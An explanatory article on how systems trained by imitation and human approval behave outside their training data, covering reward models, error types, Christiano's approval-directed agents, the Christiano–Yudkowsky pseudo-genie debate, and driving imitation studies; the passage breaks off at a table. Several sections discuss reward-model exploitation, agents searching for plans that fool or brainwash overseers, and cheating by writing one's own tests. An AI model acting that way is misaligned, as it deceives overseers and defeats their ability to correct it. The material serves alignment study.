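# How AI systems trained on human imitation and approval behave outside their training data

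## Learning from human examples and human approval, and what can go wrong in unfamiliar situations

In *imitation learning*, developers record what people did in many situations and train an AI system to do the same. In learning from approval, people judge what the system did, and developers train it towards actions that people would rate highly. Developers use a mixture of the two to train the language models behind current chatbots and coding agents. Both methods rely on predicting what people would do or approve of, based on a finite set of past cases. Since the mid-2010s, AI safety researchers have debated what happens when such a system faces a situation unlike any of those cases.

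### Two ways of learning from people

Take an invented example. A manager hands ten years of sent mail to a developer, who builds an email assistant from it. As an *imitator*, the assistant is a network that takes in a message and assigns a probability to every possible reply. Training adjusts the network until the replies that the manager really sent get high probability. The usual objective, in the notation of *Select and Improve* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, is to make this sum as large as possible over all the recorded pairs of message x and reply y:

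Σ log π(y | x)

Here π is the *policy*, the rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities of actions. Because of the logarithm, raising the probability of a real reply from 1% to 2% improves the score as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, and giving a real reply a probability near zero lowers the score greatly.

Developers cannot tell from this score alone whether a better one was possible. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a person who always solves Sudoku puzzles. An imitator that cannot solve them will score poorly on those answers. Developers can instead train a second network to tell the imitator's answers from the person's. That would catch the unsolved puzzles but miss any difference too subtle for the second network to detect.

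Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out another limit of imitation in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*: even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the people it imitates, and those people must be able to do the task.

An *approval-directed agent* avoids part of this problem. It predicts how its overseer would rate each possible action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating, one action at a time. The overseer doesn't need to be able to do the task. Leike and colleagues note that a person who cannot do a backflip could still teach one to this type of agent by rewarding the right movements. But the overseer has to recognise which individual actions lead to good outcomes and anticipate harms that appear only much later.

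Nobody can rate every draft by hand, so developers train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate an output. Raters usually see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. In the standard formula, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, each reply gets a score r, and the probability that raters prefer A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

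A lead of one point means raters should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A reward model of this kind therefore has no built-in score below which a reply is unacceptable. In *reinforcement learning*, the system then produces replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

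### How current language models combine the two

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to imitate what people have written online by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that, given "What is the capital of France?", such a model may continue with questions about the capitals of other countries. Developers change this behavior through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The model still learns to predict the next word, but now from examples of good answers. Developers usually score only its predictions of the words in the answer, so that it learns to write replies rather than questions.

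Reinforcement learning comes next. One form uses a reward model, and the other uses tasks where a program can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code with tests. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why* that examples teach form, preference ratings teach taste, and checkable rewards teach judgement. Which form developers choose depends a good deal on the task. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team did without a reward model because a program could check every task in the training set, and a learned judge would only have added noise. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, kept a reward model for open-ended answers, which a program could not check.

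The amounts of data have also changed. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, was trained with roughly 10,000 examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 problems with checkable answers. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers in practice keep updating the preference data and the reward models. The large companies publish less detail, but Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning among its training text, and OpenAI reports alignment work on GPT-6 Astra at stages from the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning.

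### Measuring how far a model has moved

Reinforcement learning on an imperfect score can pull a model a long way from the sensible text it started with, so developers usually charge it for the distance. They measure the distance by the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which captures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each possible outcome, divide the probability that distribution P gives it by the probability that distribution Q gives it, and take the logarithm. Then average these logarithms, weighting each outcome by its probability under P:

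KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The result is zero when P and Q agree everywhere. Suppose that the email assistant can answer a rude complaint in only two ways, politely or rudely. Before reinforcement learning it is polite 99% of the time, and afterwards 50% of the time. With natural logarithms:

KL(new‖old) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

KL(old‖new) = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

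The two figures differ because each one averages over a different assistant's behaviour. The new assistant is rude in half its replies, while the old one was rude in only one in a hundred, and the first figure gives those rude replies half the weight in its average. If the old assistant had been rude only once in a million replies, the first figure would be about 6.2 and the second still only 0.69.

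Reinforcement learning normally uses the first direction. Training maximises the average reward minus β · KL(new‖old), where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is largest for habits that the starting model almost never showed. Imitation uses the opposite direction. Lambert shows that maximising the log probability of people's real answers is equivalent to minimising KL(person‖imitator), which most heavily penalises failing to cover something that people do. If an imitator puts 1% of its probability on gibberish but otherwise matches the manager exactly, its penalty is only about 0.01.

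Developers compute the divergence on messages in the training set, whichever direction they use, so a small value does not limit what the assistant does with kinds of messages that were not in that set.

### Where unfamiliar situations come from

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it is used in. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. The cartoons are *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the network's training data.

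The data an AI system encounters often differs from its training data because of changes in the world that the system did not cause. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) mentions a crash-prediction system that learns from summer driving and then encounters snow.

In other cases, the system's own actions create the unfamiliar situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Shields protected the agents but earned no reward. One agent trained only in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, which left it in a situation it had rarely seen in training. It then kept picking up shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained in 100-step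 episodes had already experienced periods without monsters and did not make this mistake.

Optimisation can produce strange cases even when the world stays the same. Suppose the email assistant writes a thousand drafts and sends the one with the highest predicted approval. The reward model may be accurate on nearly all of them, with a few bad errors that hardly affect the average. But a badly overrated draft ends up at the top of the list, so the assistant sends it. Leike and colleagues call exploiting such errors possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling, and later experiments measured how quickly it sets in.

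Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "distributional shift" more narrowly, only for changes in the mechanisms that generate the data. When a policy reaches situations that the data barely covers, they classify this as a gap in the data. They also warn that good performance under one kind of shift does not establish good performance under another, which is true under either definition.

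### Four kinds of error

Now the email assistant receives its first legal threat. A lawyer writes that a customer will sue unless the firm pays £40,000 within fourteen days. The archive contains nothing like it. The manager would forward the letter to the firm's own lawyer and not reply.

The assistant might just do the job badly, thanking the lawyer for their interest and attaching a price list. This is a *competence error*, meaning poor work that shows no pattern of working against anyone. Such errors can be severe. Lambert describes a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate city streets by compass directions and then had to use left and right. Before this training, the model got 80.8% of steps right in the left-and-right version. Fine-tuning on examples cut that to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. The tasks had correct answers and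 didn't depend on anyone's approval, so the result is stronger evidence against narrow imitation than for learning from ratings.

*Drift* starts with smaller errors, which lead the assistant into unfamiliar situations where it makes more errors. Here, the assistant's first reply is nearly right, but it apologises for "our mistake", and the lawyer writes back quoting the admission. The thread is now unlike any in the archive, partly because the manager would never have written that apology, and the assistant's next reply is worse.

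A *wrong-goal error* looks much more polished, because the system competently pursues a goal its trainers did not want. For ten years, the manager's good replies had nearly always satisfied the sender, so training on them could not separate satisfying the sender from looking after the firm. The assistant therefore writes a gracious letter that accepts the claim in full and offers to pay early.

Errors of this type can be harmless. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model responded "What's 6?" They also found a more serious case in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a competence error.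 When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. It scored far below zero, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

An *exploited error* occurs only when there is a search for high scores. The assistant generates its thousand drafts, and the reward model has learned from ordinary mail that raters like firm, reassuring replies, so it gives the highest score to a draft stating that a court has already dismissed the case. No such ruling exists, and the manager would be appalled. The search has found a case where the reward model's prediction is wrong. Lambert mentions a cruder real example, in which language models repeat rare word fragments that happen to raise the score.

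A wrong-goal error and an exploited error can look identical from the outside. In a wrong-goal error, the training feedback was correct, but the system learned a rule that fitted it for the wrong reason. In an exploited error, the score given to the winning draft is wrong. Distinguishing wrong-goal errors from competence errors matters even more, because greater skill does not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that a better model of how the world works should make an agent less incompetent, but an agent that plans towards the wrong thing will then do so more effectively. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent that keeps its abilities while pursuing a wrong goal can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states.

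A system that learns from limited data could in principle make an embarrassing mistake, such as sending a price list to a lawyer, or it could skillfully campaign against the firm's interests. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2014 and 2015 that learning from people offers some protection, since even a crude model of the manager predicts that the manager would not choose or approve a disaster. But that model is least reliable on messages like the legal threat. Which of the four kinds of error should one expect there, and why would the worst be rare?

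## The case for robustness: an assistant that acts on predictions of its user

Christiano described the approval-directed agent in the post that became Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, using an AI agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each action if he thought about it at length. Christiano contrasts this with goal-directed behaviour, where an agent takes whatever action it expects to bring about some outcome.

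### How Arthur chooses

In symbols, Arthur picks the action a with the largest value of

E[ R(a) ]

Here R(a) is the rating, between 0 and 1, that Hugh would give the action after a few hours' thought, and E is the average over everything Arthur is unsure about. Arthur only predicts the ratings, and Hugh doesn't have to give them in practice, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. Arthur can also predict the ratings of a better judge than the real Hugh, such as Hugh with assistants or hindsight. An email assistant of this kind would respond to the lawyer's threat by predicting what the manager would think of each possible reply after an afternoon with the letter. Its reply may be quite different from the one the manager would write quickly between meetings.

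Whether Arthur takes a risk depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Arthur has made no mistake about Hugh and still accepts a 1% chance of disaster. Christiano suggests that Hugh should mark down behaviour for being risky, or penalise a collapse far more than needless caution. For example, if waiting always earned 0.995, Arthur would wait.

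Arthur takes an action only if it seems good to both him and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits how well Arthur can act. At chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by strengthening Hugh. Hugh could judge small steps in Arthur's search instead of the final move, and Arthur could advise him on how to set up a better overseer for Arthur's successor.

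### Three designs that look only one step ahead

In a later post, which Arbital also hosts, Christiano grouped approval-direction with two similar designs and called them all *act-based*:

- An approval-directed agent takes the action that the user would most approve of.
- An imitation learner takes the action that the user would tell it to take.
- A narrow value learner takes the action that the user would prefer it to take.

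The second definition is slightly unusual because most imitators that developers build copy what a person did, which isn't always what the person would tell a machine to do.

All three designs rely on the user's preferences about the next step. Christiano gives the example of a machine choosing a chess move. Its user might like the look of castling and also want to keep a bishop, win the game, have people respect the research team, and live a fulfilling life. These preferences range from narrow (castling) to broad (a fulfilling life). Christiano admits he cannot say exactly what makes a preference narrow, or at what scale errors stop being harmless.

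Christiano's short post *implicit consequentialism* gives what he calls the best case for these designs. A machine that does exactly what its user would tell it to do introduces no new goals. The user does any planning towards distant ends, and the machine amplifies it. Nobody specifies the machine's goals, so there is no risk of specifying them wrongly. Christiano immediately cautions that such a machine may be optimising for something internally.

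### The robustness argument

Christiano's argument that act-based systems tolerate errors takes up only three short paragraphs in the original. It has four steps:

1. Even the vaguest model of people predicts that they would not choose, approve of or want their own death.
2. A model that is wrong, but somewhere near the truth, still predicts that people want the system to ask them what to do and not to manipulate them.
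3. A system that asks and does not manipulate leaves people able to correct its remaining mistakes.
4. Therefore a wide range of wrong models leads to a good outcome in the end.

Christiano pictures a large crater of "good enough" behaviours with the right model of human preferences at its centre. Developers only have to land somewhere in the crater, because all of those behaviours lead to the same place over time.

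Suppose the email assistant wrongly believes that the manager loves long apologies. It will write some embarrassing letters, but it will probably still make the prediction that matters for safety, which is that the manager wants to hear about a £40,000 claim. Once the manager is reading the drafts, the apologies are easy to fix. By contrast, a goal-directed system that aimed to produce apologies would have a reason to keep the manager from interfering.

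### Failing gracefully

In the earlier post, Christiano also argues that approval-direction seems to "fail gracefully" when the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose Hugh is apathetic and evaluates proposed actions only superficially. Christiano expects the resulting agent to behave lackadaisically rather than energetically pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Hugh would soon notice, unless he had approved of actions that hid the problem. If Hugh underestimated Arthur's intelligence, some of it would go unused, and developers could fix this by trial and error.

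If the apathetic Hugh rates carelessly, some bad actions will get excellent ratings, and Arthur takes whichever action it expects to get the best rating. Christiano recognised this problem. He wrote that Hugh might overrate actions he doesn't understand, and that an agent maximising his approval might find those actions and take them.

Christiano's remedy was to apply the same rule inside Arthur. Under *internal approval-direction*, Arthur also chooses the steps of its own reasoning by how Hugh would rate them. Hugh would give a low rating to hunting for gaps in his judgement, so Arthur doesn't do it. The rule cannot govern every step, because predicting Hugh's rating itself takes computation. At the lowest level, a program moves data because that is the next instruction, and Christiano points out that this is also true of goal-directed programs.

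Rice, in *Possibility of act-based agents*, collects sceptics' objections, including that an approval-maximiser still picks whichever action scores highest and that nobody had written down the mathematics of an alternative. Rice also records a reply that offers some protection even without internal approval-direction. Arthur searches over single actions rather than long plans, so a scheme to brainwash Hugh would go ahead only if each step earned high approval. How much this protects Hugh depends on what counts as one action, because "handle the negotiations" leaves much more room for such a scheme than "send this email".

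### The price of borrowed foresight

Christiano conceded that all act-based systems "only have as much foresight as the user", but said this was partly why they are robust. For such a system to act wisely, its user has to be wise and roughly as intelligent as the system. He thought this was less demanding than it sounds, because a person might take days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds, and could get help from other act-based systems or from trusted experts. He also intended the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was when he wrote.

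Researchers have since trained agents in a similar way. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues, describes a method in which training does not reward an action for its later results, so the agent's foresight has to come from an overseer who approves steps that look useful. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which credits approval feedback to Christiano, the method can stop language model agents from setting up a cheat over several steps. One experiment used a programming task in which the agent writes both a piece of software and the tests for it. The same document warns that such training reduces performance and that a highly powerful agent could still exploit its overseer's approval.

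Farquhar and colleagues did not find a way to avoid the trade-off that Christiano described. In the safest form of approval they list, the overseer imagines finishing the task themselves and asks whether the agent's step would help. In a less safe form, the agent runs its whole plan in a simulator and the overseer judges the results. This overseer can approve cleverer steps, but may also reward cheating that they don't understand.

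### A person consulted once in 100,000 decisions

A system that can predict what its user would say rarely needs to ask. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes Christiano's version of this idea. Each time the system needs human feedback, it consults a person with a small probability, say 0.001%. Otherwise it predicts what the person would have said and acts on that. At this rate, a system that makes a million decisions would consult someone about ten times, so each consultation can take hours.

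The occasional consultations keep the person in practice and give the system something definite to predict. The system must not be able to tell in advance how the coin will land, so that its prediction also applies when nobody is consulted. Christiano doesn't think the system would need examples of every possible mistake. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them without ever having seen a box dropped.

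Christiano argues that when a strong predictor fails, the cause is either a rare prediction error or something that real human oversight would also have missed. A weak predictor will let through errors that a person would have caught. Even then, he argues, the system is trying to follow the person's judgement and doing so badly, rather than acting on different preferences.

### The pseudo-genie dispute

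In December 2015, Christiano debated this idea with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thought prediction errors were much more dangerous than Christiano did. Their exchange appears under Arbital's entry *Task-directed AGI*, which is about AIs that carry out human orders of limited scope. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an AI a *genie*. Yudkowsky thought a genie might be much easier to make safe than an AI that decides for itself what is good in the long run. His genie would describe its plans and their likely consequences, and people would check them before it acted.

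Christiano replied that anyone who had a safe genie could turn it into a *pseudo-genie*. Wherever the genie would consult a person, the pseudo-genie does so only with small probability and otherwise acts on the reply it predicts. The genie's one advantage is that it avoids errors in predicting people, but Christiano thought this required too much human work. If people need AI help to make a decision, and each of those AI systems must also consult people, the human work can grow exponentially.

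Yudkowsky thought the prediction was the hard part. He suggested that a cautious genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would just avoid unnecessary side effects and report the large ones, which he expected to be far easier than predicting human judgement on everything.

Christiano claimed that when the system mispredicts its user, "the resulting failures don't look malignant", though he did not claim that such errors would be rare. Both men worried about failures in which a capable system works hard towards goals that people don't share, and Christiano argued that anyone who considers misprediction catastrophic must explain how it leads to that kind of failure. He expected a pseudo-genie that misjudges its user to do things the user doesn't quite want, for a while. In the terms used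 earlier, these are competence errors, not wrong-goal errors. He was confident that the system would not predict an instruction that foreseeably led to its user's death, except in unusual cases, such as when the user had agreed to die.

Christiano then made two claims. The weak claim is that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or if the real genie would have failed catastrophically too. The strong claim is that if the person behaves sensibly, an ordinary inaccurate prediction is not enough to cause a catastrophe, and it would take one that seems obviously and badly wrong. Christiano set aside one exception, in which the AI comes to believe that it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the user. That belief might lead it to make absurd predictions.

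The weak claim looks almost true by definition. If every predicted reply matches the real one, both systems do the same thing. Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted it, as long as "good enough" prediction means "really actually accurate" and not merely reasonable given the data. But he noted two ways the match could fail. A person who has already answered 99 questions may answer the hundredth differently from someone who sees only that one. And the switch to predicted replies might create new opportunities to search for a mistaken yes.

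The second possibility matters because it can happen even when the system's predictions are correct. Earlier in the exchange, Yudkowsky had described a system that searches for proposals its user will approve and finds one that kills the user. The system correctly predicts that the user will approve it. A real genie can show a busy person only a few proposals, while a pseudo-genie can check any number against its predictions of how that person would respond. If one proposal in 100,000 would fool the user, a search through a million would turn up about ten. The weak claim therefore holds only if the conversion does not change the search.

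### Barrels, checks and rare remarks

Yudkowsky objected mainly to the words "obviously and badly wrong" in the strong claim. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red". To the person, this is obviously and badly wrong because red is nothing like white, but it was a sensible guess given the AI's evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such guesses, puts the chance of another red after nine in a row at about 91%.

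The email assistant that graciously offers to pay the lawyer's claim is in a similar position. The offer is an obvious blunder to the manager, but the assistant can find little in the archive to show that it is one.

The barrels show that a large error need not look large to the system making it. Yudkowsky's other examples involve errors that are small one at a time. In one of them, a person is supposed to check a plan from ten different angles. Suppose the person has a 40% chance of catching a serious problem at each check, independently of the others. The best single guess for any one check is that the person misses it. A predictor that always makes the best single guess therefore predicts ten misses, and the plan goes ahead. The real person would catch the problem at least once with probability

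1 − 0.6^10 ≈ 0.994

Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely, because the same person tends to miss the same things. He was more worried by an important remark that a person would make only about once in 100 rounds of instructions. If each round has an independent 1% chance, the probability that the person makes the remark at least once in 100 rounds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

A predictor that always outputs the most likely reply is right 99% of the time, but it never makes the remark, even over 1,000 rounds, when the person almost certainly would. A predictor that *samples*, drawing each reply at random according to its probability, makes the remark at least once in 63% of 100-round runs, the same rate as the person.

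This failure therefore comes from how the system picks a reply, and it can occur even when the system models the person well. The usual training of imitators already discourages it, because it heavily penalizes an imitator for giving almost no probability to something people say 1% of the time. Sampling helps less if the person keeps track of earlier rounds. Someone who has stayed silent for 99 rounds may be nearly certain to speak on the hundredth, and a predictor that treats each round separately would still miss the remark in 37% of runs. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to call this a large prediction error on the last round, and answered that there may be no last round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated ones.

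Christiano had already suggested a partial safeguard, a second network that flags any instruction with a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection. In the rare-remark case, it would flag all 100 rounds. This would help only if a person then looked at the flagged rounds, which is the work the pseudo-genie is meant to save. He added that something might go wrong if the system optimised its plans to avoid the flag, which he thought should never happen.

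Yudkowsky ended with a guess at the source of the disagreement, which he said might be a strawman. He thought that getting a smarter-than-human AI right on the first try, so that it doesn't kill people, was at least as hard as building a space shuttle, which blows up if one rubber O-ring is at the wrong temperature. He suspected that Christiano did not share the feeling that enough minor structural faults add up to certain death. Christiano agreed that they differed about the chance of catastrophe. He attributed this to different views of humanity's competence and the speed of AI progress, and thought their practical disagreements came more from different approaches to research.

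### Which steps hold up

The first step of the robustness argument has held up best. The barrels do little to weaken it, because language models now learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of evidence that people don't want to die. Yudkowsky also objected that a predictor might model people as utility maximisers and get the utility wrong, but Christiano considered that a comically bad prediction of a human being.

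It is less clear how far the first step applies to outcomes other than death. Christiano asked whether losing control of one's machines is a much subtler outcome than dying, and it probably is. A firm might gradually lose control of its assistant by giving it one more password each month, with the manager's sincere approval every time. The system also has to foresee the harm. Even an excellent model of what people want won't protect them from a bridge that the system wrongly believes is sound.

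The second step depends on the design. An approval-directed assistant can predict that the manager would like to be asked about the lawyer's letter. An imitator trained on the manager's sent mail has no examples of asking the manager, because the manager never wrote to ask for their own opinion. It might copy the manager in forwarding difficult letters, if the archive contains enough examples. But a record of the manager's own behaviour may not show that they want an assistant to ask them.

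Correction, the third step, requires someone to notice the problem while there is still time to act. That is plausible for clumsy letters, but much less so for the rare remark, where every round looks normal, or for an assistant whose overseer has learned to approve reassuring reports. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), by Gillen, criticises a later version of the crater argument on related grounds. The conclusion of that version is that a system that is nearly *corrigible* (willing to let people correct it) will tend to become more so. Gillen reads this as an abstract description of engineers who test a design, find its problems and fix them. On that reading, a system in the crater reaches the bottom only if people move it there, so the conclusion depends on how good their tests and repairs are.

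### What selects the action

All four steps also rely on an assumption that Christiano leaves unstated, that the system chooses actions because it predicts people would want them. Without this, knowing what people want doesn't make a system safe. A con artist can predict very accurately what a victim would object to, and uses the prediction to avoid getting caught.

In Christiano's simplest sketch, the assumption holds by construction. The program queries a question-answering system for how Hugh would rate each action, then takes the action with the highest rating. Developers usually build assistants differently. They train a network until its outputs earn high predicted approval, then normally deploy it without the reward model that scored it. The network may be able to predict what people would approve of, but training tests only whether its outputs score well on the training cases. A rule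 other than choosing what people would approve of could have produced the same outputs.

Christiano described a version of this problem in his original post. He doubted that developers could get an approval-directed agent by searching through many possible agents and testing only their behaviour. Agents that maximised his approval in the tests might not do so elsewhere, just as humans do not reliably maximise their number of descendants. He later changed his mind and thought such a search could probably work, though he still regarded it as the main case to solve.

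An assistant that chooses actions by predicted approval can still choose badly, depending on whose approval it predicts. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), by Byrnes, takes up a distinction that Abram Demski drew in 2018. An agent that maximises the approval it will eventually receive has a strong reason to brainwash the overseer, who will then approve. That plan scores badly if it is judged by the overseer as they are now. A real person cannot inspect millions of plans, so the agent needs a learned model of the overseer. Byrnes sees two unsolved problems with this. The model may judge plans differently from the real person, and it has no basis for judging ideas that the person has never heard of. Searching for the highest-rated plan will also tend to find plans that the model misjudges, which sampling from ordinary human actions would mostly avoid.

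In March 2016, Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the question of how much a system could learn from its overseer. On Arbital, Christiano proposed that the system learn to handle nearly all the difficulties, including unwanted side effects, from human judgements. How hard each one would be was then an empirical question, and he thought he and Yudkowsky could at least agree on that. Yudkowsky (2016) worried that nobody could answer it before the critical stage. A simple system might misbehave in ways that better prediction would fix, but perhaps not soon enough. Or it might appear to have learned the right concept perfectly because it was tested on the same problems it was trained on.

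## Driving and robot control systems trained to copy an expert

Engineers encountered drift in the late 1980s, when they first trained a vehicle to steer itself. Good drivers stay near the middle of the road, so a network that learns only from their driving has no training examples from the edge. Researchers have since worked out fairly precisely when small copying errors grow.

### A van that had to learn to recover

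Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a small neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a coarse camera image and readings from a laser range finder, and output a direction of travel. This first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct turn. It drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a person's driving, but warned that the network would need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

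The next version did learn from a driver. Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for around five minutes while the network learned to reproduce the person's steering from the camera images. Because the person kept to the middle of the road, the training data had no examples of steering back to it. Long straight stretches also made the network lose what it had learned about bends and always steer straight ahead.

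Pomerleau used software to create the missing views. It shifted each camera image sideways to make 14 more, seven on each side in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres off-centre. For each shifted image, the software also adjusted the driver's steering direction to bring the van back. The network trained on a store of 200 images. In every cycle, 15 new images replaced the ten that the network already handled best and five that the software picked at random. The random picks were meant to stop the store from filling up with the driver's occasional bad steering. Networks trained this way drove on a dirt road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

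The shifted images covered only the kind of unfamiliar situation Pomerleau had thought of. In *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, Pomerleau (1992) noted that a four-minute training run included few or no passing cars, and that the network could drive erratically when one appeared. Adding artificial examples of such rare events helped. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at speeds up to 55 miles per hour.

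### Why the cost can grow with the square of the task's length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly small copying errors can add up. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (no harm) and 1 (as bad as possible). In situations that the expert reaches, the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step. The extra cost of using the learner then has a limit, which takes four steps to derive:

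1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation that the expert would have reached. The chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is therefore at most ε.
2. After that mistake, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went. Its low error rate says nothing about such places, so in the worst case every remaining step costs 1.
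3. A first mistake at step t can therefore spoil T − t + 1 steps, counting step t itself.
4. Adding up the possibilities gives

extra cost ≤ ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2

The bound is usually stated as ε·T², which is slightly looser but also holds when the error rate varies from step to step and ε is its average.

With an error rate of one in 10,000 and a task of 1,000 steps, the expected number of lost steps would be 0.1 if each mistake affected only the step where it occurred. The usual bound is 0.0001 × 1,000² = 100 lost steps, and the sum above gives about 50. An exact calculation of the worst case gives about 48, because roughly 9.5% of runs contain a mistake and those runs lose about half their steps on average. Doubling the task length would double the 0.1 to 0.2 but quadruple the bound to 400.

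Most tasks lead to fewer mistakes than this, but some come close to the limit. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen of a system that predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous prediction. One slip makes every later prediction wrong until a second slip cancels the first. With the same error rate and length, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 47 mistakes.

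### Letting the learner drive while the expert gives the answers

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. In the first round, the expert drives and the learner trains on the recording. In the second round, the learner drives, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. Developers add these answers to the earlier recording, train a new learner on all the data, and repeat. Finally, they keep the version that performs best in validation.

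The error rate ε now describes situations that the learner itself reaches. To bound the cost, imagine that the learner controls the first t steps and the expert takes over for the rest. Compare this with a run in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The two differ by a single action of the learner's. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Each of the learner's steps then adds at most u·ε on average, so

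extra cost ≤ u·T·ε

If a wrong action does at most five steps' worth of damage, the expected extra damage in the example above is at most 0.5 steps' worth.

The growth is linear only if the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong turn sends the van over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The learner must also be able to match the expert in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which may be harder than matching a recording of the expert driving well.

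Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A learner trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off, even when it was given more laps, because most of them were alike. A learner trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A learner that copied it often got stuck right against one, a position it had never seen in training. Learners trained with DAgger also got stuck in early rounds, but they were then given the expert's action for that position and learned to jump free. The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner's previous guess was only a small part of its next input. DAgger raised the share of correct characters in that task from 83.6% to 85.5%.

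DAgger requires an expert who can say what to do in every situation the learner reaches, and some of those situations may be too dangerous to put a human driver in. Some later methods reduce the expert's work by asking the expert only when the learner is unsure.

### Copying the wrong cue

A network trained to copy a driver can drive worse when it is given more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn from the same driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, while the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so the light predicts braking very well in the recordings. The first network learns to brake when the light is on. But when that network is driving, the light stays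 off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls this the "latching problem", because the copier latches onto traces of past actions. The hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light, but the network has learned to respond to the light.

Testing the network on more recordings of the same driver won't reveal the fault, because the light predicts braking there too. De Haan and colleagues reprint a striking example from Wang and colleagues, who trained two otherwise identical networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One of them also received the car's recent path. It was better at predicting the demonstrations and worse at driving:

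| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
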